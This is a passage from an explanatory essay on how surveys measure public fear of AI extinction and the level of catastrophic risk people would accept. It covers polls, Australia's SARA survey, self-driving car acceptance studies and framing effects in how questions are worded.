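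Quinnipiac asked its question about daily life in March, before the warnings, and again in September, after them, and the answers barely changed. Fear of extinction could have increased anyway, because a person who started to worry about human survival in September might still expect AI to be useful at work. YouGov reported in late September that concerns were rising quickly. But nobody appears to have asked Americans the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after the warnings, which would have been the best way to measure their effect.

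### Why a common fear can be a low priority

Few people act on the fear that AI could end humanity, even if most Americans share it. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people joined a February 2026 march in London that its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. It also notes that AI was not among the 16 national problems in Gallup's March 2026 survey of Americans' worries, which health care topped, with 61% worrying about it a great deal.

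Gallup's list is weak evidence that AI catastrophe is rarely on people's minds, because people can't say how much they worry about a problem that the pollster leaves out. Pew and Roy Morgan offer better evidence. Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that AI is not a front-of-mind topic for most people, and that up to about a fifth choose "not sure" on some questions. Roy Morgan asked Australians to explain in their own words why AI creates more problems than it solves. The five most common reasons were a loss of critical thinking and creativity, inaccuracy, environmental harm, misinformation and job losses. Extinction was not among them, although a quarter of the sample said yes when asked about it directly.

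Part of the explanation is that people can be concerned about many things at once. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control, and respondents could pick both. People asked to name the *most* important problem have to choose. Ruth's sister is in hospital now, so Ruth might sensibly name health care even if she thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100.

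Voting is also a poor way for people to act on their fear of AI when the parties don't offer a clear choice. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Someone in that last group could consider AI the greatest danger in the world and still choose a candidate based on another issue, such as taxes.

A resident can oppose a data centre at a planning meeting and may well succeed. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while expectations for AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People seem to mobilise against AI when there is something nearby to stop. By contrast, one more person joining a march or cancelling a chatbot subscription would hardly change the chance of extinction.

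Another explanation is that some people may say AI could destroy humanity because the question suggests it, without believing it firmly enough to act on it. Both explanations are probably true of some people, and a single poll can't distinguish between them. But ranking a danger below health care doesn't mean accepting it. Most people would also rank asteroid impacts below health care, and few would agree to let a company make one more likely.

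### Why a slowdown doesn't imply a limit

If a person wants AI slowed because of the danger of extinction, we can infer that she thinks the risk on the current course is higher than she would accept. Suppose Ruth and Maya both think the risk is 10%, but Ruth would accept 0.1% and Maya would accept 8%. Both would call the risk moderate, say that AI is moving too fast and support a slowdown. Yet Maya's limit is 80 times as high as Ruth's, and safety measures that cut the risk by a fifth would satisfy Maya.

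Even this inference fails if people want a slowdown for other reasons. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He could want AI slowed even if he thought the chance of extinction was zero. An NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) has the same problem. Of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in February and March 2026, 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Weighing costs against benefits is closer to judging acceptability than reporting worry is, but respondents could have been thinking of lost jobs, higher electricity bills or human extinction.

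The Politico poll doesn't show whether anyone sees a serious risk and accepts it anyway. In the poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction and 52% didn't choose a pause, so at least 15% must have done both. But these people may not have wanted to continue either, because about a fifth of respondents chose neither pausing nor continuing. Only 31% wanted to continue, and since 63% and 31% add up to 94%, the two groups might not overlap at all. Politico could settle this by publishing how people who gave each answer about the risk answered the question about pausing. That would show whether anyone accepts a "moderate" risk of destruction, but not what probability they consider moderate.

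The polls are more informative about the conditions people attach to running a risk. Under the Health and Safety Executive's definition, people who tolerate a risk trust that someone is controlling it properly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most voters also think the Trump administration and Congress take AI's risks too lightly, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). By the Executive's definition, many Americans therefore don't tolerate the risk they are exposed to, whatever its size.

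Independent safety standards might supply some of that trust, and 86% of Americans support them. But Quinnipiac's question didn't specify how strict the standards would be. A respondent who said yes could have had in mind a rule that allows a 1% chance of extinction or a one-in-a-million chance.

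## Surveys that ask for the acceptable level itself

Researchers can find out what risk people would accept by offering them one and seeing whether they take it. A team at the University of Queensland (UQ) did this in its Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which covered 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel, the psychologist who led the survey, reported the main results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

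Of those surveyed, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

UQ's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025. Noetel's article doesn't quote the questions, so readers can't tell whether respondents saw aviation's death rate before answering, or whether they could answer "not sure" to the 1% gamble. For the first SARA, in early 2024, the team recruited people from an online panel, set quotas for age, gender and state, and adjusted the answers to match the census. With 933 people, the sampling error on the 50% figure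 is about three points either way, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Ten years for 4.5 percentage points

If the catastrophe is human extinction, a 5% risk means 400 million expected deaths and a 0.5% risk means 40 million. The ten-year delay therefore saves 360 million expected lives, or 36 million per year of delay.

Waiting would also lead to deaths if advanced AI would cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years. If AI would have prevented more than 60% of those deaths from the start, the ten-year delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented, leaving aside everyone who would be born later. For a 50-year delay that reduced the risk by the same amount, the threshold falls to 12%.

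The delay could also cost a lot of money. In one of Jones's scenarios, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Starting that growth ten years later would leave people with 53% less to spend at every later date, for as long as the growth lasted. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a figure of similar size using a theoretical model, in which a planner who cares about everyone's wellbeing would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction.

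Few respondents probably had costs like these in mind. Ruth, for instance, might picture the delay as ten more years with today's chatbots, which would hardly be a sacrifice.

Someone who supports the delay, like someone who supports a slowdown, could have almost any limit on acceptable risk. Ruth would choose the delay even though the remaining 0.5% risk is five times what she would accept. People who oppose the delay may find a 5% risk acceptable, or they may doubt that every country would wait.

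Support for a 50-year delay is more surprising. A 40-year-old who chooses it would be 90 before advanced AI arrives. If the reduction in risk was again 4.5 points, at least half of respondents would wait about 11 years for each percentage point of reduction. They may care a lot about later generations, or expect little benefit from advanced AI for themselves. They may also have paid little attention to the number of years.

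### A 1% risk in exchange for longer lives

A 40-year-old with 40 years left who only wanted a long life would gain from the gamble at any risk below one in three. At a risk of one in a hundred, she would have a 99% chance of living 60 more years, so she could expect 59.4 years instead of 40. Yet half the respondents refused that risk.

A respondent could have sensible reasons to refuse. The catastrophe might also kill her children and prevent anyone else from being born. She might not believe AI would deliver the benefits, or might not want to live to 100. She might think nobody is entitled to gamble with other people's lives, in which case she would probably refuse a risk of 0.001% as well. The published result covers only one probability, so readers can't use it to tell Ruth, whose limit is 0.1%, from someone whose limit is zero.

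Only 6% of respondents didn't ask for aviation-grade safety. If everyone who didn't refuse the gamble accepted it, 50% accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe, so at least 44% of respondents, or about 410 people, both accepted that risk and asked for aviation-grade safety.

These two answers imply very different numbers of deaths. Noetel puts deaths in commercial aviation at about 150 a year, which adds up to 11,100 from 2027 through 2100. A 1% risk of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths, or 7,200 times as many.

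The answers could still be consistent, because people can reasonably accept more risk for more benefit. In the simple model described earlier, the largest acceptable risk is proportional to the benefit, so accepting 7,200 times the risk requires 7,200 times the benefit. A year of life is worth $250,000 by Jones's figures, so 20 extra years are worth $5 million. A benefit 7,200 times smaller is worth about $700, roughly the price of three years of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. The 410 people would be consistent if they were thinking of everyday AI when they answered the aviation question.

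That would make their answers consistent. But if people had chatbots in mind when they asked for aviation-grade safety, the 94% figure doesn't show how much risk of extinction they would accept from a technology that might give them 20 more years of life.

### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard people expect, and compares this to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. 4,000 times 150 deaths a year is 600,000, which is about how many people would die in a year if five planes carrying 330 people each crashed every day.

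The article cites expert forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 2% and 12% by 2100, but it doesn't show how a 2% risk becomes 600,000 deaths a year. Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, fit almost exactly. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of the world's eight billion people, the expected deaths are

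0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 0.8 billion ≈ 44 million

Over 74 years, this comes to 600,000 a year. The tournament's AI experts gave estimates of 12% and 3%. By the same method, those estimates make AI about 28,000 times as deadly as aviation, compared with Noetel's figure of 30,000 for AI experts.

The multiple depends heavily on the unit. The table compares aviation with a 2% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. The last row uses the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this limit to one failure per 114,155 years of continuous flight.

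| Unit | Aviation | AI | AI ÷ aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year, if every AI catastrophe kills everyone | 150 | 2.2 million | 14,000 |
| Deaths per year, with the tournament's mix of catastrophes | 150 | 600,000 | 4,000 |
| Deaths per year, if every AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 150 | 220,000 | 1,400 |
| Yearly risk of death for someone who takes ten flights a year, with the same mix | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 13,000 | 225 |
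| Chance of a catastrophic event per year of continuous operation | 1 in 114,155 | 1 in 3,700 | 31 |

Deaths per year are a poor measure of how safe flying is, because they depend on how much people fly. If people took twice as many flights and each was as safe as before, aviation deaths would double to 300 a year. By this measure, AI would then be only 2,000 times riskier than aviation, although neither technology had changed. The risk per flight avoids this problem, but AI has no unit of use comparable to a flight. The last row has a different weakness, since it counts a plane crash and the death of billions as one event each.

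Noetel's comparison depends heavily on the choice of aviation. Road traffic kills about 1.25 million people a year worldwide, so by the same method driving is more than 8,000 times as risky as flying, and AI is about half as risky as driving. People who would refuse to fly if there were five crashes a day may still accept the risk of driving.

Daily plane crashes are also a different kind of danger, because regulators would ground the planes after the first few and look for the fault. The forecast for AI is a roughly 2% chance that a single catastrophe kills hundreds of millions of people or more by 2100, perhaps with no opportunity to correct the mistake.

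Taken literally, aviation-grade safety would be a very strict limit on catastrophic risk. It would allow 11,100 expected deaths by 2100, equivalent to about a 1 in 720,000 chance of extinction. Ruth's limit of 0.1% is 720 times higher, and the 0.5% risk left after the ten-year delay is 3,600 times higher.

### How much of the gap survives

Given the forecasts, Noetel could make a good defence of the claim that AI is riskier than flying, whatever the exact multiple. AI comes out riskier than aviation in every row of the table, and the calculation starts from the lowest of the forecasts he cites, while some AI researchers and company leaders put the risk as high as 25%. But this doesn't show that the public's limit for catastrophic AI risk is the aviation standard.

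The survey gives much stronger support to a narrower claim. Half of respondents refused a 1% risk even when the researchers offered them enormous benefits. If the lowest forecast of 2% is right, AI is at least twice as risky as half of Australians would accept. This comparison doesn't require converting the risk into plane crashes. The answers are also more informative than a general wish for safety, because refusing the risk meant giving up the benefits. We don't know whether people who would accept 1% would also accept 2%.

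The public would accept less risk than forecasters estimate, but many Australians may not believe the forecasters. In an October 2025 Roy Morgan poll, only a quarter said AI presents a risk of extinction in the next two decades. The share was highest among 25–34-year-olds, at 32%. People who think the risk is close to zero can be content with AI however strict their limit is.

Noetel could also point out that only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When they had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. They could not answer that the government would get the balance about right, so the 74% may include some who lean only slightly towards more regulation. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,010 Australian adults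 in January 2026. Many believed that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, but Calabrese describes Australians as wanting guardrails rather than opposing innovation.

### Other surveys of AI risk

SARA appears to be the only survey that has asked the public to accept or refuse a stated probability of AI catastrophe, though other researchers have asked similar questions.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the danger of superintelligent AI. They asked how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.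 Kestin and Soares did not ask what probability would be low enough, and their answer options wouldn't have worked well for that question, because the lowest, "under 5%", covers both Ruth's limit of 0.1% and Tom's of 2%.

Noetel was also the corresponding author of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged how likely and how severe the harms were, which is a different question from how much risk is acceptable.

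*Support for AI Development* (2024) found that people who are more willing to take risks in general also agree more that AI development should continue. Each extra point of willingness on a scale from 0 to 10 went with 0.2 points more agreement, so someone at the top of the scale would be about two points more supportive than someone at the bottom. But we can't infer from a person's rating of 7 whether she would accept a 1% chance of extinction.

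Even Kieslich and colleagues, who asked survey respondents whether the benefits of legal AI outweighed the risks, gave them no probability to consider. The respondents read a story about an AI that mishandles a rental dispute and rated its harms as moderately severe, at 3.02 out of 5. Their answers therefore tell us little about the risks people would accept from an AI that could kill them.

### Self-driving cars

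Psychologists have measured acceptable risk more thoroughly for self-driving cars. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) then repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea.

Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. They randomly assigned each person to judge either ordinary cars or self-driving cars. Each participant saw a series of death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year to 1 in 10 million, and chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve to the results:

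share who accept = a − b × log(death rate)

They estimated *a* and *b* separately for each type of car. Solving the formula for the death rate gives the rate that any chosen share of people would accept. The table shows the rates that half of the participants would accept.

| Country | Acceptable with human drivers | Acceptable with self-driving cars | Actual death rate on the roads |
|---|---|---|---|
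| South Korea | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| China | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 5,300 |

When the researchers averaged the comparison over acceptance shares from 30% to 80%, self-driving cars had to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. The ratios were lower for crashes that only injured people (4.0 and 2.4) or only damaged property (3.5 in both countries).

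Unlike SARA's single gamble, this design shows how acceptance changes as the risk rises. Because nobody judged both kinds of car, participants also couldn't adjust one answer to look consistent with the other. Researchers could do the same for AI by showing people chances of catastrophe from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million while keeping the benefits the same.

The results also show why a ratio is not enough. Half of the Chinese participants would accept the death rate from ordinary cars only if it were about 90 times lower than it is. For half of the South Koreans, it would have to be eight times lower. Both groups live with the real rate anyway because they need to get around, which the Health and Safety Executive would call tolerating the risk rather than accepting it.

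The four-to-five-times ratio compares two levels of risk that people called acceptable, both far below the actual death rate, but several people have overlooked this when using the results. *Risks of the New Ride*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, divides the actual global rate of 17.4 deaths per 100,000 by four or five and concludes that about three to five deaths per 100,000 would be acceptable for self-driving cars. Half of the Chinese participants would accept only 0.05 per 100,000, which is at least 60 times stricter. An engineering paper, *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, also treats the four-to-five-times figure as what society requires.

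Liu, Yang and Xu themselves proposed two limits. Self-driving cars would be *tolerable* if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, and *broadly acceptable* if their risk were about one hundredth of the current risk on the roads. A regulator who wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose between these two standards, which differ by a factor of at least twenty.

### Why people demand more from machines

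To find out why people are stricter with self-driving cars, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride. Some imagined a human driver and others a self-driving car, and in both cases the driving was as safe as the average human's. Students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4 on a ten-point scale). They also trusted it less and felt more fear and dread. Lower trust statistically accounted for most of the difference in acceptance, while fear and dread accounted for none of it. A study of 273 South Korean students gave similar results, although fear and dread helped explain why they were less willing to ride in the self-driving car.

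The students may not have believed that the self-driving car was as safe as the researchers said. People who suspect that a safety figure is too optimistic may demand a car that is five times as safe on paper to get one that is as safe in reality. They could then demand less once they trusted the figures. However, the researchers measured trust at the same time as acceptance, so some students may have reported trusting the car *because* they found its risk acceptable.

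In a further test, 120 South Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk as acceptable as that of a human-driven taxi (4.6 for both), though they still dreaded it more. This fits the earlier ratio, but the researchers didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, which might have been just as acceptable.

Americans also want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), which shares its title with the 1978 study, reports two national surveys and an experiment. In the first survey, 1,745 people chose the smallest reduction in accidents, compared with the average driver, at which they would accept a ride. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. A 50% reduction means the car is twice as safe, 75% four times and 90% ten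 times. Of those asked about a self-driving car, only 11% would ride in one that reduced accidents by 10%.

Part of the reason is that people think highly of their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves as safer demanded more safety from the car. Most drivers could be safer than the average, because a small number of drunk or reckless drivers may cause a large share of crashes. But only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, and in the second survey the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

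This survey of 896 people measured safety by rank among drivers, because many participants in the first survey might have misread "percentage of accidents eliminated" as a rank. This possible misreading makes it risky to convert the first survey's answers into an exact "times safer" figure. In both surveys, though, people were generally stricter with self-driving cars than with human drivers at the higher levels of safety. Shariff and colleagues attribute this to *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better.

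The researchers then tried to lower people's demands in an experiment with 1,925 online workers. They told half the workers that most people overrate themselves. Those workers ranked their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd, and became less strict about human drivers, but stayed about as strict about self-driving cars. Overconfidence in their own driving therefore seems to explain less of their strictness about self-driving cars than the surveys suggested.

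People may also object more strongly to harm from something that was meant to protect them. The paper describes research by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted almost twice the total risk to avoid being harmed by the vaccine. Companies that advertise self-driving cars as life-saving may provoke the same reaction when one of their cars kills somebody.

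Some objections to self-driving cars have little to do with crashes. A taxi driver, for example, might reject a perfectly safe car because it would take her job. Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, surveyed 2,000 South Koreans in 2019 and asked them to consider the technology as if they were taxi drivers. Their responses helped predict their acceptance of the technology, as did their knowledge, their image of it and the risks they perceived.

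Strict safety demands can lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The cars would start saving lives sooner and improve faster with more experience on the road. Like Starr's trial and error, this argument for starting early is much weaker for a technology that could cause human extinction.

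### Demands and behaviour

Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. It may seem odd that so many people are willing to ride in one if most people say they want a self-driving car to be several times as safe as a human driver.

This needn't be a contradiction, for at least two reasons. First, robotaxi companies can fill their cars with a small minority of the population, and even the 11% of Americans who would ride in a car that was only 10% safer would be far more than enough. Second, some people hardly care about safety. In the second American survey, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it was among the least safe 1% of drivers, while only one person said the same of a human driver.

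Self-driving cars may also be as safe as the participants demanded. By 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, was reporting about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. By that measure its cars are about five times as safe, in line with what the Chinese and South Korean participants wanted. A passenger with a strict limit could check the figure before deciding to ride. However, the figure covers injuries, and fatal crashes are so rare that comparing them reliably takes far more driving.

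The popularity of robotaxis therefore doesn't show that people exaggerate in surveys. Ridership also doesn't measure how much risk is acceptable to pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to it. A better test would be to ask people how much risk they would accept, tell them how safe the local robotaxis are, and then record who takes a ride.

Shariff and colleagues warned that real behaviour could differ a lot from the answers to their hypothetical questions, and mentioned anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly became comfortable once in the car. If this is common, passengers are becoming comfortable on little evidence of safety. Almost every first ride would end safely even if self-driving cars were twice as deadly as human drivers.

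## How wording and answer format change the results

Suppose one pollster tells Ruth that a plan for AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another tells her that it has a 95% chance of avoiding one. If she rejects the plan in the first poll and accepts it in the second, the difference is a *framing effect*, because both pollsters gave her the same fact. If the second pollster had also said that China would build the same AI anyway, Ruth might have changed her answer because of the new information, which could be reasonable.

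*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that tests the effects of both framing and new information. Participants give their views on AI, read a packet about an AI system and then answer again. Some packets describe the system in human-like language and others avoid it. A separate "Doomsday" packet gives people new claims to consider, in articles about severe, large-scale risks. The researchers added it to check that one reading session could shift views at all.

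### Verbal scales and typed percentages

In spring 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans twice about extinction from AI and got answers that seem to conflict. In April, 2,444 adults answered on a verbal scale. About 66% rated extinction within ten years "not at all likely", and 46% gave the same rating to extinction within 50 years. In June, 2,407 adults typed a percentage for the chance of extinction by 2100, and their answers had a median of 15% and a mean of 26%.

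In the survey, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction was 26%, higher than the median of 15% because some people typed very large numbers. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of Americans would have typed zero. Reports of the same survey could therefore give very different figures, depending on whether they use the mean, the median or the most common answer.

The different time periods explain part of the conflict between the two surveys. If the danger is the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 comes to about 10% over 50 years and 2% over ten. Someone with that view could reasonably call extinction "slightly likely" within 50 years, which was the median answer in April, and "not at all likely" within ten.

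The zero answers are harder to reconcile. If the two samples held similar views, about a third of Americans would call extinction within 50 years "not at all likely" but type a number above zero for 2100. A few may expect the danger only after the 2070s, but many probably typed 1% to mean "hardly any chance".

People also attach very different numbers to the same words. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in an interview that she had to be an optimist about AI, and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. On a verbal scale, she might have looked less worried than Ruth, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

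This makes verbal scales almost useless for measuring how much risk people would accept. If a survey asked whether people would accept a catastrophe that was "not at all likely", Ruth could say yes thinking of 0.1%, while her neighbour said yes thinking of one in a million.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of answer format comes from an online survey of 912 college graduates, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. These answers look sensible next to the tournament's. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median for extinction from any cause was 1% among superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, and 6% among experts.

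The institute then asked the same graduates a different question. It first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", beside examples | First estimate ÷ second |
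|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

A 1 in 30 million chance of extinction means about 270 expected deaths, or fewer than four a year until 2100. By that measure, AI would be about 40 times less deadly than commercial aviation, whereas a 2% chance of extinction would make it 14,000 times more deadly.

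Writing "1 in 50" instead of "2%" changes only the framing, but the follow-up also included examples, which gave people new information. A graduate who learned the odds of dying from lightning might have realised that 2% was 6,000 times higher and sincerely revised her estimate.

But the examples could also have acted as *anchors*, numbers that pull answers towards them even when they are irrelevant to the question. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the team later reran the survey without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant that extinction from AI is as unlikely as anything can be. If so, their answers depended on which examples the researchers chose.

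Percentages can also skew answers, because people mostly see them in the range from 1% to 99%, and someone who wants to give a very low answer may stop at 1%. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested a way to test whether tiny estimates come from the rare events used as examples or from the odds format. Researchers could show some people the rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and have others answer in odds after seeing everyday events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6). Tiny estimates from only the first group would point to the examples, and from only the second, to the format.

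The same problem could affect forecasters. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. At the time of the interview, Karger's team hadn't tested this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events. If the odds format cut superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 100, far less than it cut the graduates', Noetel's aviation multiple would fall from 4,000 to 40.

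Researchers can at least test which format makes people more accurate by asking questions with known answers, such as how many people lightning kills. Karger described one such experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats seemed to produce better forecasts of unlikely events. The early results covered only a few hundred people.

Risk tolerance can't be checked this way, because no record of past events can show that Ruth's limit of 0.1% is wrong. The graduates also gave only estimates, so their answers don't show whether the format changes what people would accept, though it easily could. Ruth might type 0.1% because it looks like a very small number, but write "1 in 10 million" if she had just read about lightning. If the format also cut her estimate of the danger by the same factor, both numbers would change, but she would still want AI to be 100 times safer. Researchers could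 test this by asking people for an estimate and a limit in each format.

### Whether the question suggests the danger

Merely asking people about AI extinction may also make it seem plausible. Critics have made this complaint about surveys of experts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers because many questions seemed to assume an existential threat. For some questions, respondents had to suppose that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task.

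In April 2023, YouGov changed one of its public polls in response to similar feedback. In the original poll of 20,810 Americans, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. But respondents had just answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a proposed pause in AI development. The pause question quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

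The new poll of 1,000 people moved the pause question to the end and dropped the one about intelligence. It first asked about the chance of humanity ending from any cause, then about AI alongside eight other possible causes. People could answer that it was "impossible" for AI to end humanity, and 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned.

That is good evidence that the original order and the missing "impossible" option didn't create the concern. But individual changes could still have had effects that cancelled out, because YouGov made them all at once. For example, the "impossible" option may have lowered concern about AI while the questions about the end of humanity raised it.

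The new poll also showed that naming a cause can raise concern. Before reading about any particular cause, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov calls this the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Alternatively, some people may not have thought of nuclear war until they read about it in the survey. A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, which suggests that some people say they are concerned about almost anything a pollster lists.

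YouGov also randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question that April, with short statements from both sides and a neutral answer option.

| Question about a pause | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov's first poll, citing technology leaders' warning | 69% | 13% | 84% |
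| YouGov's second poll, same wording | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov's second poll, with critics' reply added | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov's second poll, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Rethink Priorities, both sides and a neutral option | 51% | 25% | 67% |

In the second poll, the warning and the critics' reply made little difference. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the poll could easily have missed an effect of five points. The largest gap between any two of YouGov's results for the *same* wording was eight points. The first poll took place soon after the technology leaders published their letter, and the pause question came earlier in that poll than in the second, so either the news or the question order could explain the fall.

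### Naming threats without a list

Pollsters can avoid suggesting AI by letting people name the threats themselves. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 58% of Britons would mention climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI.

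In 2023, YouGov gave Britons a list of causes and let them choose up to three. About 17% chose AI. Elsey and Moss point out that respondents seem to have chosen only about two causes each, which should have lowered every percentage. The share who chose climate change was lower, at 38%, so the share for AI was probably higher because AI was on the list.

The list may have introduced some people to an idea they found plausible. Others may have already believed it but been afraid of looking silly if they brought it up. Rethink Priorities had looked for this embarrassment in the United States by asking people what *other* Americans believed. The median guess was that 13% thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, compared with the 9% who said so themselves. The small gap suggests that few people were hiding their fears, though people may also be bad at guessing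 what others think.

The table shows how much the apparent concern depends on what people have to do.

| Task | Where and when | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate concern about each of nine causes | US, April 2023 | 46% concerned, fifth of nine |
| Rate the likelihood of each of nine causes | US, April 2023 | 44% at least somewhat likely, seventh of nine |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% |
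| Name three causes without a list | Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| Choose the single most likely cause from a list | US, April 2023 | 4%, last of the five specific causes |

These results are compatible. A respondent who thought nuclear war had an 11% chance of ending humanity and AI had a 10% chance would look unconcerned about AI in their answer to the last question.

Open questions are more useful for measuring change if researchers keep the wording the same. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports four American surveys that each asked about 300 people to name three possible causes of extinction. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With samples of this size, the 24% could be off by about five points, but the rise since 2022 is too large to be chance.

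The post calls the method rough because some participants don't take the questions seriously. It also says that when asked to type a percentage, many people gave a probability of extinction from AI, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't seem to see AI as an extinction risk. This is another reason to treat Rethink Priorities' median of 15% with caution. Still, the two kinds of answer usually showed similar trends.

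### Stories and messages about catastrophe

Some critics of AI worry that stories about extinction distract people from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few opening lines. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style similar across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

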